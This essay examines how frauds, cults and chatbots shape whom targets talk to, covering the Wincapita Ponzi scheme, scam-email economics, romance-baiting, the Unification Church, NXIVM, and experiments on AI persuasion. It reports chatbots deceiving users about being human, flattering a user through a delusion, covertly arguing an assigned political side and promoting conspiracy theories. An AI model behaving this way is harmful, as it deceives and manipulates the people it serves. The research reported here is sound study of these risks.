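A Ponzi scheme pays existing investors with money from new ones. An affinity fraud recruits through ties that people already trust, such as a workplace or a church. Wincapita, which ran in Finland from 2003 to 2008, was both. It claimed to profit first from betting on horses and later from trading currencies, but it did neither.

Nobody could join the scheme without an invitation from a member who knew them personally. Rantala (2016), in *How Do Investment Ideas Spread through Social Interaction?*, used police interviews with more than 3,000 investors to trace who had invited whom. The scheme reached over 10,000 members, or about one Finn in 500, although only 25% of the investors in the data had recruited anybody. The median recruiter brought in two people, and the single most active recruiter brought in 120. The most active recruiters were typically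 men with high incomes, and most had positions that brought them into daily contact with many people. They included sales representatives, company managers and people active in religious communities.

The scheme could spread much faster because of these few recruiters. The longest chain of invitations from the founder to any investor had 15 steps. Rantala simulated a network with the same share of recruiters and the same average number of recruits, but without the extremes, and it took an average of 161 steps to reach as many people. The published version, Rantala (2019), adds that people invested more when the person who invited them was older, richer or better educated than they were. Some may have asked themselves whether they trusted their friend, because that was easier to answer than whether they trusted the scheme.

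Recruiters earned a €200 bonus and a fifth of their recruits' supposed profits, so they had a reason to exaggerate, but they hardly needed to. Members could withdraw their money after six months, when it had grown several-fold on paper, and most people joined after their inviter had reached that point. Inviters who had withdrawn money could truthfully say so.

Suppose Tom hears about such a scheme. He thinks there is a 20% chance that it is genuine, a 20% chance that it is a Ponzi scheme, and a 60% chance that somebody will vanish with his first payment. Then a friend shows him a bank statement with a withdrawal from the scheme. This rules out the third possibility, and because the other two were equally likely, Tom should now think there is a 50% chance that the scheme is genuine. If it is a Ponzi scheme, his friend's honest evidence and his own correct reasoning have made him much more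 likely to invest in it.

If nine more friends show him their withdrawals, his estimate should stay at 50%, because a Ponzi scheme that still has cash pays everybody, just as a genuine fund would. Treating the nine withdrawals as further proof would be an error similar to correlation neglect, since all ten payments came from the same account.

Such a scheme can't go on paying everyone. If ten people invest €1,000 each and all withdraw €2,000 six months later, the scheme needs 20 new investors to pay them. If each new group does the same, the number needed doubles every six months, and after five years it is more than 10,000. But if only two of the first ten withdraw, the scheme needs just four new investors, and the two who were paid can reassure the other eight. About a quarter of Wincapita's investors ever took money out, while the rest had only a balance shown on a website.

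Even Wincapita restricted who could talk to whom. Its rules encouraged private invitations but banned members from writing about it on websites, in forums or in mass emails. In September 2007 a television journalist suggested that it might be a Ponzi scheme. Many investors later told the police that the coverage had strengthened their faith in it. When the scheme carried on, they assumed the authorities had investigated and found nothing wrong. The authorities had little evidence, because nobody had yet lost any money.

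In March 2008 the founder shut down the website and fled. About 26% of the investors had joined that year and never had a chance to withdraw anything. According to *Household Responses to Phantom Riches* (Knüpfer, Rantala and colleagues, 2023), investors' income from work began to fall when they joined, which is consistent with their working less because they thought they were rich. It fell again when the scheme collapsed, and in the long run they lost twice as much income from work as they had lost on the investment itself.

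### Putting off the people who would ask

Other scammers write emails so implausible that most people laugh at them. They neither isolate their targets nor pay them. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) examined a collection of scam emails, 51% of which mentioned Nigeria, although many people already associated the country with this fraud.

Herley argues that sending an email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence that takes somebody's time. The scammer therefore wants replies only from people who will pay. Anyone who uses a search engine or "consults sensible family" is likely to drop out eventually, and losing them at the start saves that time.

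If every paying victim is worth a net gain G and every other correspondent costs C, then

profit = victims × G − other replies × C

Answering everyone who replies is profitable only if more than C/(G + C) of them become victims, where G is the gain from each victim and C is the cost of each failure. If 1% become victims, G must be more than 99 times C. The table uses invented numbers, with G set at $2,000.

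| Opening email | Replies | Victims | Profit if a failure costs $20 | Profit if a failure costs $1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible | 1,000 | 5 | −$9,900 | $9,005 |
| Absurd | 100 | 3 | $4,060 | $5,903 |

When each failure costs the scammer $20, the absurd email makes money even though it catches fewer people. Only people who don't check fall for it, so the scammer doesn't have to isolate them.

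Herley's argument is neat, but he has no data on which emails succeed. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* suggests that the Nigerian emails may come from unsuccessful beginners who copy an old format because it takes little effort, while a few better-written emails make most of the money. We can't determine which account is right by counting the emails scammers send.

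The last column suggests what AI might change. If a chatbot can handle the correspondence cheaply, the scammer no longer has to deter people who might ask their families, and the plausible email becomes the better choice. More targets would then have someone to consult, and the scammer would have to deal with that during the conversation.

### Seven days with a friendly stranger

Romance-baiting scammers spend weeks befriending a target by text message, then steer the target towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in these operations, many of them forced to by traffickers.

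The scammers combine several of the methods above. They drop targets who keep raising doubts and move the rest to encrypted apps. One worker described persuading targets to prove their commitment by deleting their dating apps. Later, the scammers let the target make small, real withdrawals from the investment platform, as Wincapita did, so a target who tells a sister about the investment can show her money that has arrived.

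All 34 insiders interviewed since mid-2024 said they used AI every day, mostly to translate, polish or draft messages. None reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish. They said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. That may not last, since the price of using models has been falling.

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could win people's trust. They told 22 people that the study was about online relationships and asked them to text each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. One partner was a person and the other was an AI instructed to deny being one. Participants rated the AI higher on trust (p = 0.007). On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI compared with 18% for the human.

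With 22 participants, those percentages represent about ten people and about four people. The two partners also recommended different apps, for different reasons, and the human partners were university recruits with six hours' training. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) cites the result as direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators at building trust and getting people to comply. That claim is too strong, because no professional scammer took part and nobody had to risk money.

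The instructions told participants not to discuss the study or their experience with anyone until it had ended for everybody. Researchers have good reasons for such a rule, but scammers impose a similar one. The study's rule applied to both partners, so it doesn't obviously favour the AI in the comparison. But nobody knows how many of the ten would have installed the app if they had first described their partner to someone they knew.

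A flatmate might have helped. Some participants had briefly wondered whether their partner was an AI, and one asked him directly and believed his answer. When the researchers revealed at the end that one of the two was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, which is probably part of it, but guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. The participants had noticed enough to tell the two apart once somebody raised the question.

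So far, software is a poor substitute for the flatmate. Gressel and colleagues tested three commercial content filters on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations, and none were detected. The filters checked each message separately, and each one was friendly.

### How many people know better?

Whether a fraudster should fear conversation depends largely on whether other targets already hold evidence that contradicts the story. Suppose a share b of the people a target might ask have lost money to the same fraud and will say so. If the target asks k of them, the chance of hearing from at least one victim is

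1 − (1 − b)ᵏ

If b, the share of people who would tell you they had been cheated, is 2%, asking ten people gives you an 18% chance of hearing from at least one victim. If only one victim in five admits to the loss, b falls to 0.4% and the chance falls to 4%. Goffman's gangs kept b low by "cooling out" their marks, which meant consoling them so that they wouldn't complain. Today, shame keeps some victims quiet. In the 2019 survey, between 36% and 43% of each group, including those who had lost money themselves, thought fraud victims were gullible.

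A confidence man or a romance scammer leaves behind people who have lost their money, so b is above zero from the first victim, and the fraudster has to keep new targets away from old ones. In a Ponzi scheme, b stays at zero as long as the payments continue, no matter how many people the target asks. Outsiders can still work out that the returns are impossible, as the Finnish journalist more or less did, but they can't point to a victim.

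A Wincapita member who phoned fifty others in February 2008 would probably have found nobody who had been refused a withdrawal. By the middle of March, all fifty would have lost access to their money. Some members still insisted to the police that the club had been genuine.

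## How do cults control whom members talk to, and does it work?

A romance scammer has to manage a target's conversations for a few weeks, but a group that wants people to give up their careers, move in together and marry strangers has to do it for years. In the 1970s, many parents feared that the Unification Church, whose members outsiders called "Moonies," had found a way to do this that hardly anyone could resist.

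The word "cult" usually condemns a group as well as describing it, so many scholars write "new religious movement" instead. Critics may then accuse them of taking the group's side. Barker (2011), a sociologist of religion, recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that opponents of these movements called her a "cult apologist", although she gave evidence in court both for and against the movements.

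### Plenty of company and nobody to confide in

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton gave the classic account of controlled communication in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961). He had interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through the Chinese Communist programme of "thought reform", which many of the Westerners underwent in prison. He listed eight features of the environment they described. The first was "milieu control", which meant control over everything people see, hear, read and say, and as far as possible over what they say to themselves.

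Milieu control can isolate people without leaving them alone. The prisoners Lifton studied often shared a cell with people who argued with them all day and pressed them to confess, and they had nobody they could safely tell about their doubts. Only a few of the Westerners were still convinced when Lifton met them after their release, so the control seems to have worked mainly while it lasted.

Barker noticed something similar when she lived in Unification Church centres, although the members weren't prisoners. Members could hardly discuss their doubts with outsiders, whom they saw as satanic, or with one another, because a fellow member might feel obliged to tell the leaders. They could talk to Barker, who lived among them but wasn't a member.

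A small example shows why the second barrier is so effective. Suppose four of the ten people in a house secretly have doubts. If one of them confides in a random housemate, there is a 3 in 9 chance that the housemate is another doubter and a 6 in 9 chance that it is someone who may report the conversation. Each of the four may sensibly keep quiet, without the leaders having to listen in on anyone, and each will then see nine housemates who appear to believe.

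Newcomers had even less privacy. A guest at a week-long workshop in Barrytown, New York, described having to rebel against a "buddy system" and demand short periods of free conversation. When the guest wanted to leave, the taxi the hosts had promised to call never came, and a backpack went missing until the guest threatened to sue. This is one person's account, but it shows that guests could resist.

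### A thousand weekend guests

The church gave Barker a list of its British members, and she interviewed a random sample of them, usually for eight hours or more. She also tracked more than a thousand guests who signed up for the church's live-in workshops in and around London during 1979. About 90% of them did not join, and most of those who joined had left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator (1984), reviewing her book about the research, reported that only 4% of the guests were full-time members two years later, although their hosts had never left them alone for a moment.

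Of every 1,000 guests, about 900 went home, 100 joined for more than a week, and 40 were still full-time members after two years. Barker concluded that the church's methods were neither irresistible nor irreversible, and her figures strongly support this. People were leaving almost as fast as others joined, which is why the church had fewer than 150 members in Britain when its opponents imagined tens of thousands.

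The methods may still have been effective. Forty full-time workers from a thousand weekend guests is a good result for the group, which can tolerate 900 refusals if each takes only some meals and attention. To learn what the constant company added, Barker would have needed to compare these guests with others who heard the same lectures but could go for a walk with a friend afterwards. Nobody has run that comparison. The guests had also agreed to come, so they were probably more interested than most people.

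Some parents used isolation too, paying "deprogrammers", sometimes tens of thousands of pounds or dollars, to kidnap their adult children and lock them up until they renounced the group. Barker reports that many of these people went back to the movement more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents. Most would probably have left anyway, and the kidnapping cut them off from relatives who might have helped them leave.

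### Friends inside and friends outside

The American study *Psychological induction into the large-group* (Galanter, 1980) tested people during a 21-day series of Unification Church workshops. After the first two days, 71% dropped out. Another 20% left later, and 9% joined. The early dropouts had liked the group less and accepted less of its creed than those who carried on. The late dropouts were as attached to the group as the joiners and believed its teachings as much, but the joiners had weaker personal ties outside it.

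The two groups had received about the same direct effect, in the sense used for the isolated-subject tests, and friends elsewhere seem to explain why some people joined and others dropped out. A questionnaire about belief would not have told the groups apart. The result is striking, but it comes from very few people. Barker counts 104 potential converts, so the comparison is between about nine joiners and about 21 late dropouts. Lonely people may also have had other reasons to join, such as wanting somewhere to live.

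John Lofland and Rodney Stark had reached a similar view in 1965, after Lofland spent time with a small group of the church's early American followers. They argued that converts typically formed close bonds with members and had few outside attachments, or only ones that didn't interfere. An outside friend who lived far away, or was also looking for a new religion, did little to prevent conversion. But Lofland and Stark built the theory from the people they had watched convert, so it is hard to know how many others met the same conditions and did not convert.

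Stark and William Bainbridge (1980) later obtained figures on how much friends inside a group help recruitment, from a Mormon mission in the American north-west. Missionaries who knocked on strangers' doors made a convert about once in a thousand attempts. When they met someone in the home of that person's Mormon friend or relative, they succeeded about half the time. Part of that gap must come from selection, because people invite the friends who already seem interested.

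The apocalyptic sect described in *When The Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) grew almost entirely through friends and relatives, as the Wincapita fraud did. The researchers had no reliable count, but most people who attended all of its evening talks seem to have become believers. Its leader, Leland Jensen, had found his first followers among fellow inmates of a Montana prison, where friends from outside could not easily visit them.

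A group that cuts its members off from outsiders makes it harder to recruit through their friends. David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson (1980) found that 82% of the members they sampled from Nichiren Shoshu, an American Buddhist movement, had joined through people they already knew. The Hare Krishna movement, which expected its members to give up their former lives, had to rely much more on approaching strangers in public places.

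Suppose a group of 100 loses ten members a year and gains ten, eight of them through members' outside friends. If it bans outside friendships, it will gain only two a year, so it will shrink unless departures fall from ten to two. A leader who wants a large following therefore has reason to let members see their friends, but one who wants a small, completely obedient following may accept the loss.

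### The group that waited for a flood

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) was for decades the best-known evidence that believers can keep one another believing. For the book, the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter studied the followers of Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that aliens would rescue her group by flying saucer. They and their paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe. The psychologists reported that committed followers who waited together kept their faith when nothing happened and began trying to convert others, while those who faced the failure alone were more likely to give up their faith.

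That would be a remarkable case of amplification, since the group would have persuaded its members to disbelieve what they could see from the window. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) challenges almost all of this account. He used Festinger's newly unsealed papers and magazines of the time, and concludes that the central claims are false and that the authors knew they were.

The group had tried to win converts well before the prophesied date. Martin's follower Charles Laughead sent editors two letters about the prophecy, and a magazine printed both, although the book says that apparently nobody published the first. The researchers' own notes describe him and others working hard to win over five visiting teenagers. The group broke up soon after the date passed. Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the aliens to pick her up physically, and none of the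 24 volumes of her later teachings defends the prophecy.

Kelly's most damaging evidence concerns what the researchers did inside the group. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, they and their observers made up about a third of its members. These false peers were influential. An observer called Liz won acceptance by inventing a dream in which a shining man saved her from a flood. Martin was impressed that Liz and another observer, Frank, had turned up so mysteriously, and took their stories as independent confirmation, although both worked for the same research team.

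Riecken, whom the group revered as "Brother Henry", played a larger part that night. When the saucers didn't come, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him and made an emotional speech about why he could not let himself doubt. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message that became the official explanation, that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Riecken had doubted aloud and then given in, much as the AI called Yuu did in the Japanese experiment, except that nobody knew he was acting.

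Replies so far answer only part of this. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruitment, and that Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFO belief deepened after the prophecy failed. Kelly answers that only belief in the specific prophecy should count, because all three had believed in aliens before it. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026) defends the psychological theory that Festinger based partly on this case. It points to thousands of later experiments and says the theory never predicted that stronger belief would last forever. But it responds to a magazine article and does not mention Brother Henry.

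Kelly makes a stronger case about the researchers' conduct than about what the followers ended up believing. He found no record that Laughead or his wife formally recanted, and most of the other members are still known only by pseudonyms. Followers may also have kept beliefs they stopped mentioning. But the burden of proof is on the original claim, and the book offers little evidence for it even if taken at face value. Discover notes that the group split up within weeks and that there is little sign that the other members believed for more than a few days.

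The study is now almost useless as evidence on whether the company of other believers protects belief. The people who chose to wait at Martin's house were probably the most committed to begin with, and researchers among them revived their faith. The episode is still good evidence that a few false peers can easily steer a small group, although the study wasn't designed to show this.

### When the bombs did not drop

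Balch and colleagues offer a better test, because they had the leader's permission to be there and didn't pose as believers. The leader, a chiropractor named Jensen, predicted nuclear war for 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. About 150 people in four states planned to enter fallout shelters. The researchers joined some of them underground and interviewed 41 followers over the next six months.

They took the 1956 account of Martin's group at face value and compared the group with the Church of the True Word, whose members had gone into shelters to await a nuclear attack.

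| Group | Contact after the prophecy failed | Belief afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Martin's followers | Together in one house, with researchers among them | Disputed |
| Church of the True Word | Several shelters, linked to the leaders by intercom | Stayed firm |
| Jensen's followers in Missoula, Montana | Scattered, with no meeting of the whole group for 17 days | Shaken, but only four defected within six months |
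| Jensen's followers in other states | Far from Jensen, who had no plan for reaching them | Nearly all gave up |

Balch and colleagues conclude that how followers react to a failed prophecy depends less on individual psychology than on their social situation at the time. The True Word leaders could answer each doubt as it came up, and 103 of their 135 followers stayed underground for 42 days. Jensen's explanations spread slowly by word of mouth. All of his followers in Arkansas defected, and only three in Colorado are known to have remained.

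The pattern fits the idea that isolation from fellow believers weakens faith, but distance from Missoula went along with other things. Some followers had moved nearly 2,000 miles to be near Jensen, and people who do that are probably harder to disillusion. (Kelly lists the True Word study among those that contradict Festinger, and it does on recruitment, since its members made no effort to find converts. On belief, by Balch and colleagues' account, it agrees with him.)

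The Missoula group also stayed together without comparing notes. A few hours after the bombs failed to fall, a large party from one shelter went out to dinner, and nobody mentioned it. They ate mostly in silence, with some small talk, so a doubter at the table would have seen no sign that anyone else had doubts. Some members took months to admit to the researchers how shaken they had been, while others claimed that they had always been sceptical.

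### A secret between friends

NXIVM was a company near Albany, New York, that sold self-improvement courses. Its founder, Keith Raniere, also controlled a secret society called DOS. According to evidence at his 2019 trial, each new member promised to obey the woman who had recruited her, often a friend. She also handed over "collateral", such as nude photographs or damaging statements about her family, which the group could release if she broke her silence. Recruiters told many of the women that DOS was for women only and hid that Raniere ran it.

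In her memoir *Scarred* (2019), Sarah Edmondson, who helped run NXIVM's centre in Vancouver, describes how one of her closest friends recruited her into DOS. In early 2017 a doctor branded her and several other women with a symbol that contained Raniere's initials, though she had been told it stood for the elements.

Edmondson says a conversation with Mark Vicente, another senior member, helped her leave. Vicente had heard rumours about a secret group that he couldn't join because he was a man. Edmondson knew about it from the inside and had sworn not to tell, but once she broke her vow, each could fill gaps in what the other knew. They and others left, and Edmondson took her story to the *New York Times*, which published it that October. Federal prosecutors charged Raniere the following year, and a judge later sentenced him to 120 years in prison.

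Talking exposed the lie about who was in charge, but it didn't remove the threat posed by the photographs. Like Irving's threat to Tonya, that threat didn't depend on keeping the target ignorant. Edmondson and Vicente may have helped each other by showing that somebody could refuse, as Milgram's defiant actors did for his volunteers. This account also comes from people who left. Several DOS members were still defending Raniere in public in 2020, after the trial evidence had come out, so knowing what the others knew did not turn everyone against him.

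### Alone with a chatbot

Some families of people who developed delusions while using chatbots have compared the experience to losing a relative to a cult. The evidence is anecdotal and comes mostly from journalists and support groups. Nobody knows how common such cases are, or how often a friend stops one before anyone reports on it.

In August 2025, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the *New York Times* used a full chat transcript to describe the case of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto. Brooks spent about 300 hours in three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He asked the chatbot more than fifty times whether the discovery was real, and it kept reassuring him. He also wrote to experts, who mostly didn't reply. He stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to a different chatbot, Google's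 Gemini, which told him that it was almost certainly not real.

The second opinion seems to have helped because it came from outside the conversation, rather than because another company made the model. When the reporters gave Gemini and another rival model the existing conversation to continue, both went along with the delusion much as ChatGPT had. A friend who had read three weeks of enthusiastic messages might also have found it harder to object than one who heard only the claim.

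Brooks later became involved with the Human Line Project, a support group founded in 2025 by Étienne Brisson, a Canadian whose relative had been through a similar crisis. Members who compared their experiences noticed that their chatbots had used the same odd vocabulary, much of it about spirals and recursion, and had told each of them they were special. The compliment was harder to believe once they knew others had received it too, as with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

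Other users have compared transcripts and drawn the opposite conclusion. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay published on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez collected posts from online communities whose members believed that their chatbots had awakened. Members posted messages their chatbots had written and shared prompts that could bring out a similar character in other people's chatbots. When a stranger's chatbot also began to talk about spirals, they took it as a sign that something real was speaking through both, although the two chatbots were often the same model and had sometimes received the same prompt. Lopez worked from public posts, so she couldn't tell how many writers were sincere and how many were playing a game.

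## Do AI persuasion results hold up outside the isolated test?

Participants in an isolated-subject test are paid to discuss a topic the researchers chose, whereas Allan Brooks spent 300 hours with ChatGPT without being paid. To learn how persuasive a chatbot is when people use it for their own purposes, researchers have to include persuasion in its answers to ordinary requests and wait to see whether it works.

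### Eight weeks of quiet arguments

Velez and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2026. They built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and the other features of a commercial product, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the platform. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody. The chatbot could spend one or two sentences per conversation on the subject, and only when the conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation. The other 1,738 people used the same chatbot without those instructions. At the end, 632 of them had one open conversation about basic income with a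 chatbot that argued against their view, as in a standard persuasion test.

The table shows how far each method moved people towards the side the chatbot argued. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. For the last row, the researchers treated answers to a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as if they were votes.

| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
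| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in the ballot (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert arguments. The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, and the one-point shift in the ballot could easily be due to chance.

### Few arguments, and weak ones

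Many participants never heard the arguments. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it comes up naturally when people talk about money and work, but after five weeks the chatbot had mentioned it to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economics story to everybody's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. That nearly doubled the share who had received a mention, but by the end of the study the chatbot had still never mentioned basic income to 40% of the group.

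Limited exposure explains only part of the gap. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those people, they moved by about 0.068 standard deviations on average, less than a fifth of the 0.36 produced by the open conversation. Had the covert arguments been as effective as the open conversation, the average effect across everyone would have been 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 standard deviations. So reaching only half the people cut the effect roughly in half, and the arguments' weaker effect on those who heard them cut it by a further factor of about five.

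The arguments were probably weak because they were short. A typical covert conversation had 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in a typical open one. People in the open group also rated their views straight after the chat, while someone in the covert group might have read the chatbot's two sentences three weeks before rating theirs. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099, though the researchers didn't choose those people at random.

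Participants who were likely to hear more arguments didn't change their views more. The third whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for persuasion averaged 1.9 persuasive conversations each, the bottom third averaged 0.8, and the effect was about the same in both groups. But the difference between one passing remark and two is small, so this is little evidence of what twenty would do.

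### What the field experiment leaves out

Even if the tenfold gap reflects the difference between a laboratory and real life, it doesn't measure the effect of talking with friends. The 0.034 includes any effect of participants' conversations about the chatbot's remarks, but the study had no comparison group that didn't discuss the remarks, and neither did the follow-up surveys by Hackenburg and colleagues.

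Saturation was also close to zero. The three states have about 37 million registered voters, so roughly one in 26,000 was in the covert group, and hardly any participant can have had a friend who was also in it. The chatbot argued against each person's own view. If two friends in the group had compared notes, a supporter and an opponent of basic income would have discovered that it had told them opposite things, while two supporters would have found that it had argued the same side to both.

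The covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to say that the platform felt biased or was trying to persuade them (by about 0.12 standard deviations in each case), and slightly less willing to recommend it to a friend. Velez and colleagues treat these reactions as a commercial risk for a company that slants its chatbot. They could also lead users to compare notes, and a user who ignores a faint suspicion may take it more seriously once she learns that five others share it. This had no chance to happen in the study because its 1,422 participants were strangers spread over three states.

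### A chatbot first, then a person

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 participants discussed whether economic growth helps to protect the environment, first with a chatbot and then by text with a person. The chatbot was based on GPT-3.5, an old model by then, and either opposed whatever the participant said, agreed with it, or gave an argument on each side.

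Of the people who talked to the opposing chatbot, 59% changed their position, compared with 33% for the agreeing chatbot and 31% for the balanced one. Song and colleagues say they compared the positions people gave before and after the chatbot, although they describe the result as a shift in the later discussion with a person. The changes they counted therefore happened before that discussion began, and it is not known how many lasted through it.

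The changes are also hard to interpret. Nine of the 27 people whose chatbot agreed with them changed position anyway. Only four people in the whole experiment started out undecided, so at least five of those nine moved away from a view the chatbot had just supported. Some of the movement in all three groups may have been ordinary wavering.

The human partner was an assistant who followed a script, disagreeing with the participant for about ten minutes and then moving towards a consensus. The assistant wasn't a fellow target either, hadn't talked to the chatbot, and couldn't say what it had told anybody else.

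Song and colleagues found that people who had just used the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of their exchanges with the assistant, compared with 31% among people who had used the opposing one. Open disagreement was rare in every group. If chatbots that agree with everything make their users more agreeable for the next half hour, those users may resist less when a friend questions what they were told, even when the friend is wrong.

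### What people believe and what they post

A message spreads only if people are willing to pass it on. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured belief and willingness to share in the same people. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it.

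The first study used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, so the truth had no clear advantage. The standard version of GPT-4o gave similar results. When told to use only accurate arguments, the model still reduced belief by 11 points but raised belief by less than 5.

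In the fourth study, 1,272 people also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The table shows the results when the researchers told four newer models to promote the theory.

| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief (points) | Change in share of people who would post in favour (percentage points) |
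| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory, contrary to its instructions. The other three models raised belief a good deal, but none of their increases in posting was large enough to rule out chance. But when the models argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points.

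Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, a debunking could gain more from retelling than a conspiracy theory does. Suppose that each moves its listener by 12 points, so the two would score the same in a test of isolated subjects. If the debunking passes on 0.3 of its effect at each step and the conspiracy theory passes on 0.1, the multiplier formula gives a total of 12 ÷ 0.7 = 17 points for the debunking and 12 ÷ 0.9 = 13 points for the conspiracy theory.

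However, these posts had no readers, and people may tell their family what they wouldn't post under their own name. The participants were also unsure of their theories to begin with, whereas the Arizona voters who believed that felt-tip pens had spoiled their ballots were quick to post about it.

The same studies give some evidence of how well new beliefs stand up to an informed critic. After the persuasion, participants were told that the AI might have misled them. They then talked to another AI that had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the persuasion. A friend usually can't rebut the claims this well. Priya's husband, for example, hasn't read the transcript and may be no better informed than she is.

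A friend could at least warn someone that a chatbot is meant to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this kind of warning with a campaign chatbot and found that it reduced the chatbot's effect by 6.8 points. People who were warned also argued back more and found the chatbot colder. But that warning came from the researchers, and a friend's would often come after the chatbot had already persuaded the person. A warning isn't a complete defence either. In the field experiment, people who had the open conversation were well aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, yet that conversation shifted people's views ten times as far as the covert one did.

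### The case that tests overstate AI's power

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Researchers in an isolated-subject test make sure that subjects receive the message, which Simon considers the harder step. He cites the same team's estimate that, including the cost of reaching voters, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful but modest, even though AI writes arguments almost for free, because campaigns still have to pay to get people's attention.

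Tadepalli calls the tests "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention and treat the AI as a trusted source. He reports that many campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026 had access to models like those in the tests, and that some used them to hold text conversations with voters. In one campaign, he says, 1.7% of targets replied, and 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

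Other figures are similar. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that a group supporting Chris Taylor, a candidate for Wisconsin's supreme court, used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million undecided voters, and just over 10,000 responded. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner in a firm that runs such chatbots said that 5 to 10% of people reply. But he also said that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Both could be true if each person got several texts.

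The Wisconsin figures show how much attention matters. Suppose, generously, that all 10,000 people who replied were as easy to persuade as the people in the open conversation about basic income, where votes on an imaginary ballot shifted by 21 percentage points. That would be 2,100 votes, or about one for every 500 people texted. Talk among voters would have to multiply that effect about a hundredfold for the average across everyone texted to reach 21 points. Even the 2010 Facebook banner, which had an unusually large estimated spillover, brought out only about six voters in total for each one it moved directly.

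The effects also fade with time. The AISI study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that shifts in people's moral judgements lasted at least two weeks, which is a long time for one short conversation to have an effect, though not compared with the length of an election campaign.

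Tadepalli's other evidence from the midterms is weaker. He notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and that Republicans spent about 90% of it but lost badly. The polls had also underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas a late surge of successful AI persuasion should have made the polls overestimate them.

But viewers can't argue with an advertisement, even one made with AI. We also can't know how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Polls miss for many reasons, and an error of four points would hide an effect of half a point. The final polls would already have included any voters whom AI had persuaded by then. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republican strategists in April were using AI mainly to simulate voters' reactions and follow trends on social media. AI agents that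 would phone voters to persuade them were still "on the horizon".

The low reply rates may be due to texting as much as to the AI. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* reports that political texts of any kind have only slight effects on turnout. Some campaigns also wanted to use the chatbots to make voters feel heard. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who was "personally pretty against AI" but used it to text voters for this reason.

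Attention is a smaller obstacle when people bring the question to the chatbot themselves. In a pilot before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with either a chatbot secretly instructed to defend it or a balanced one. The slanted chatbot moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as the eight weeks of remarks about basic income. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and had almost disappeared after nine.

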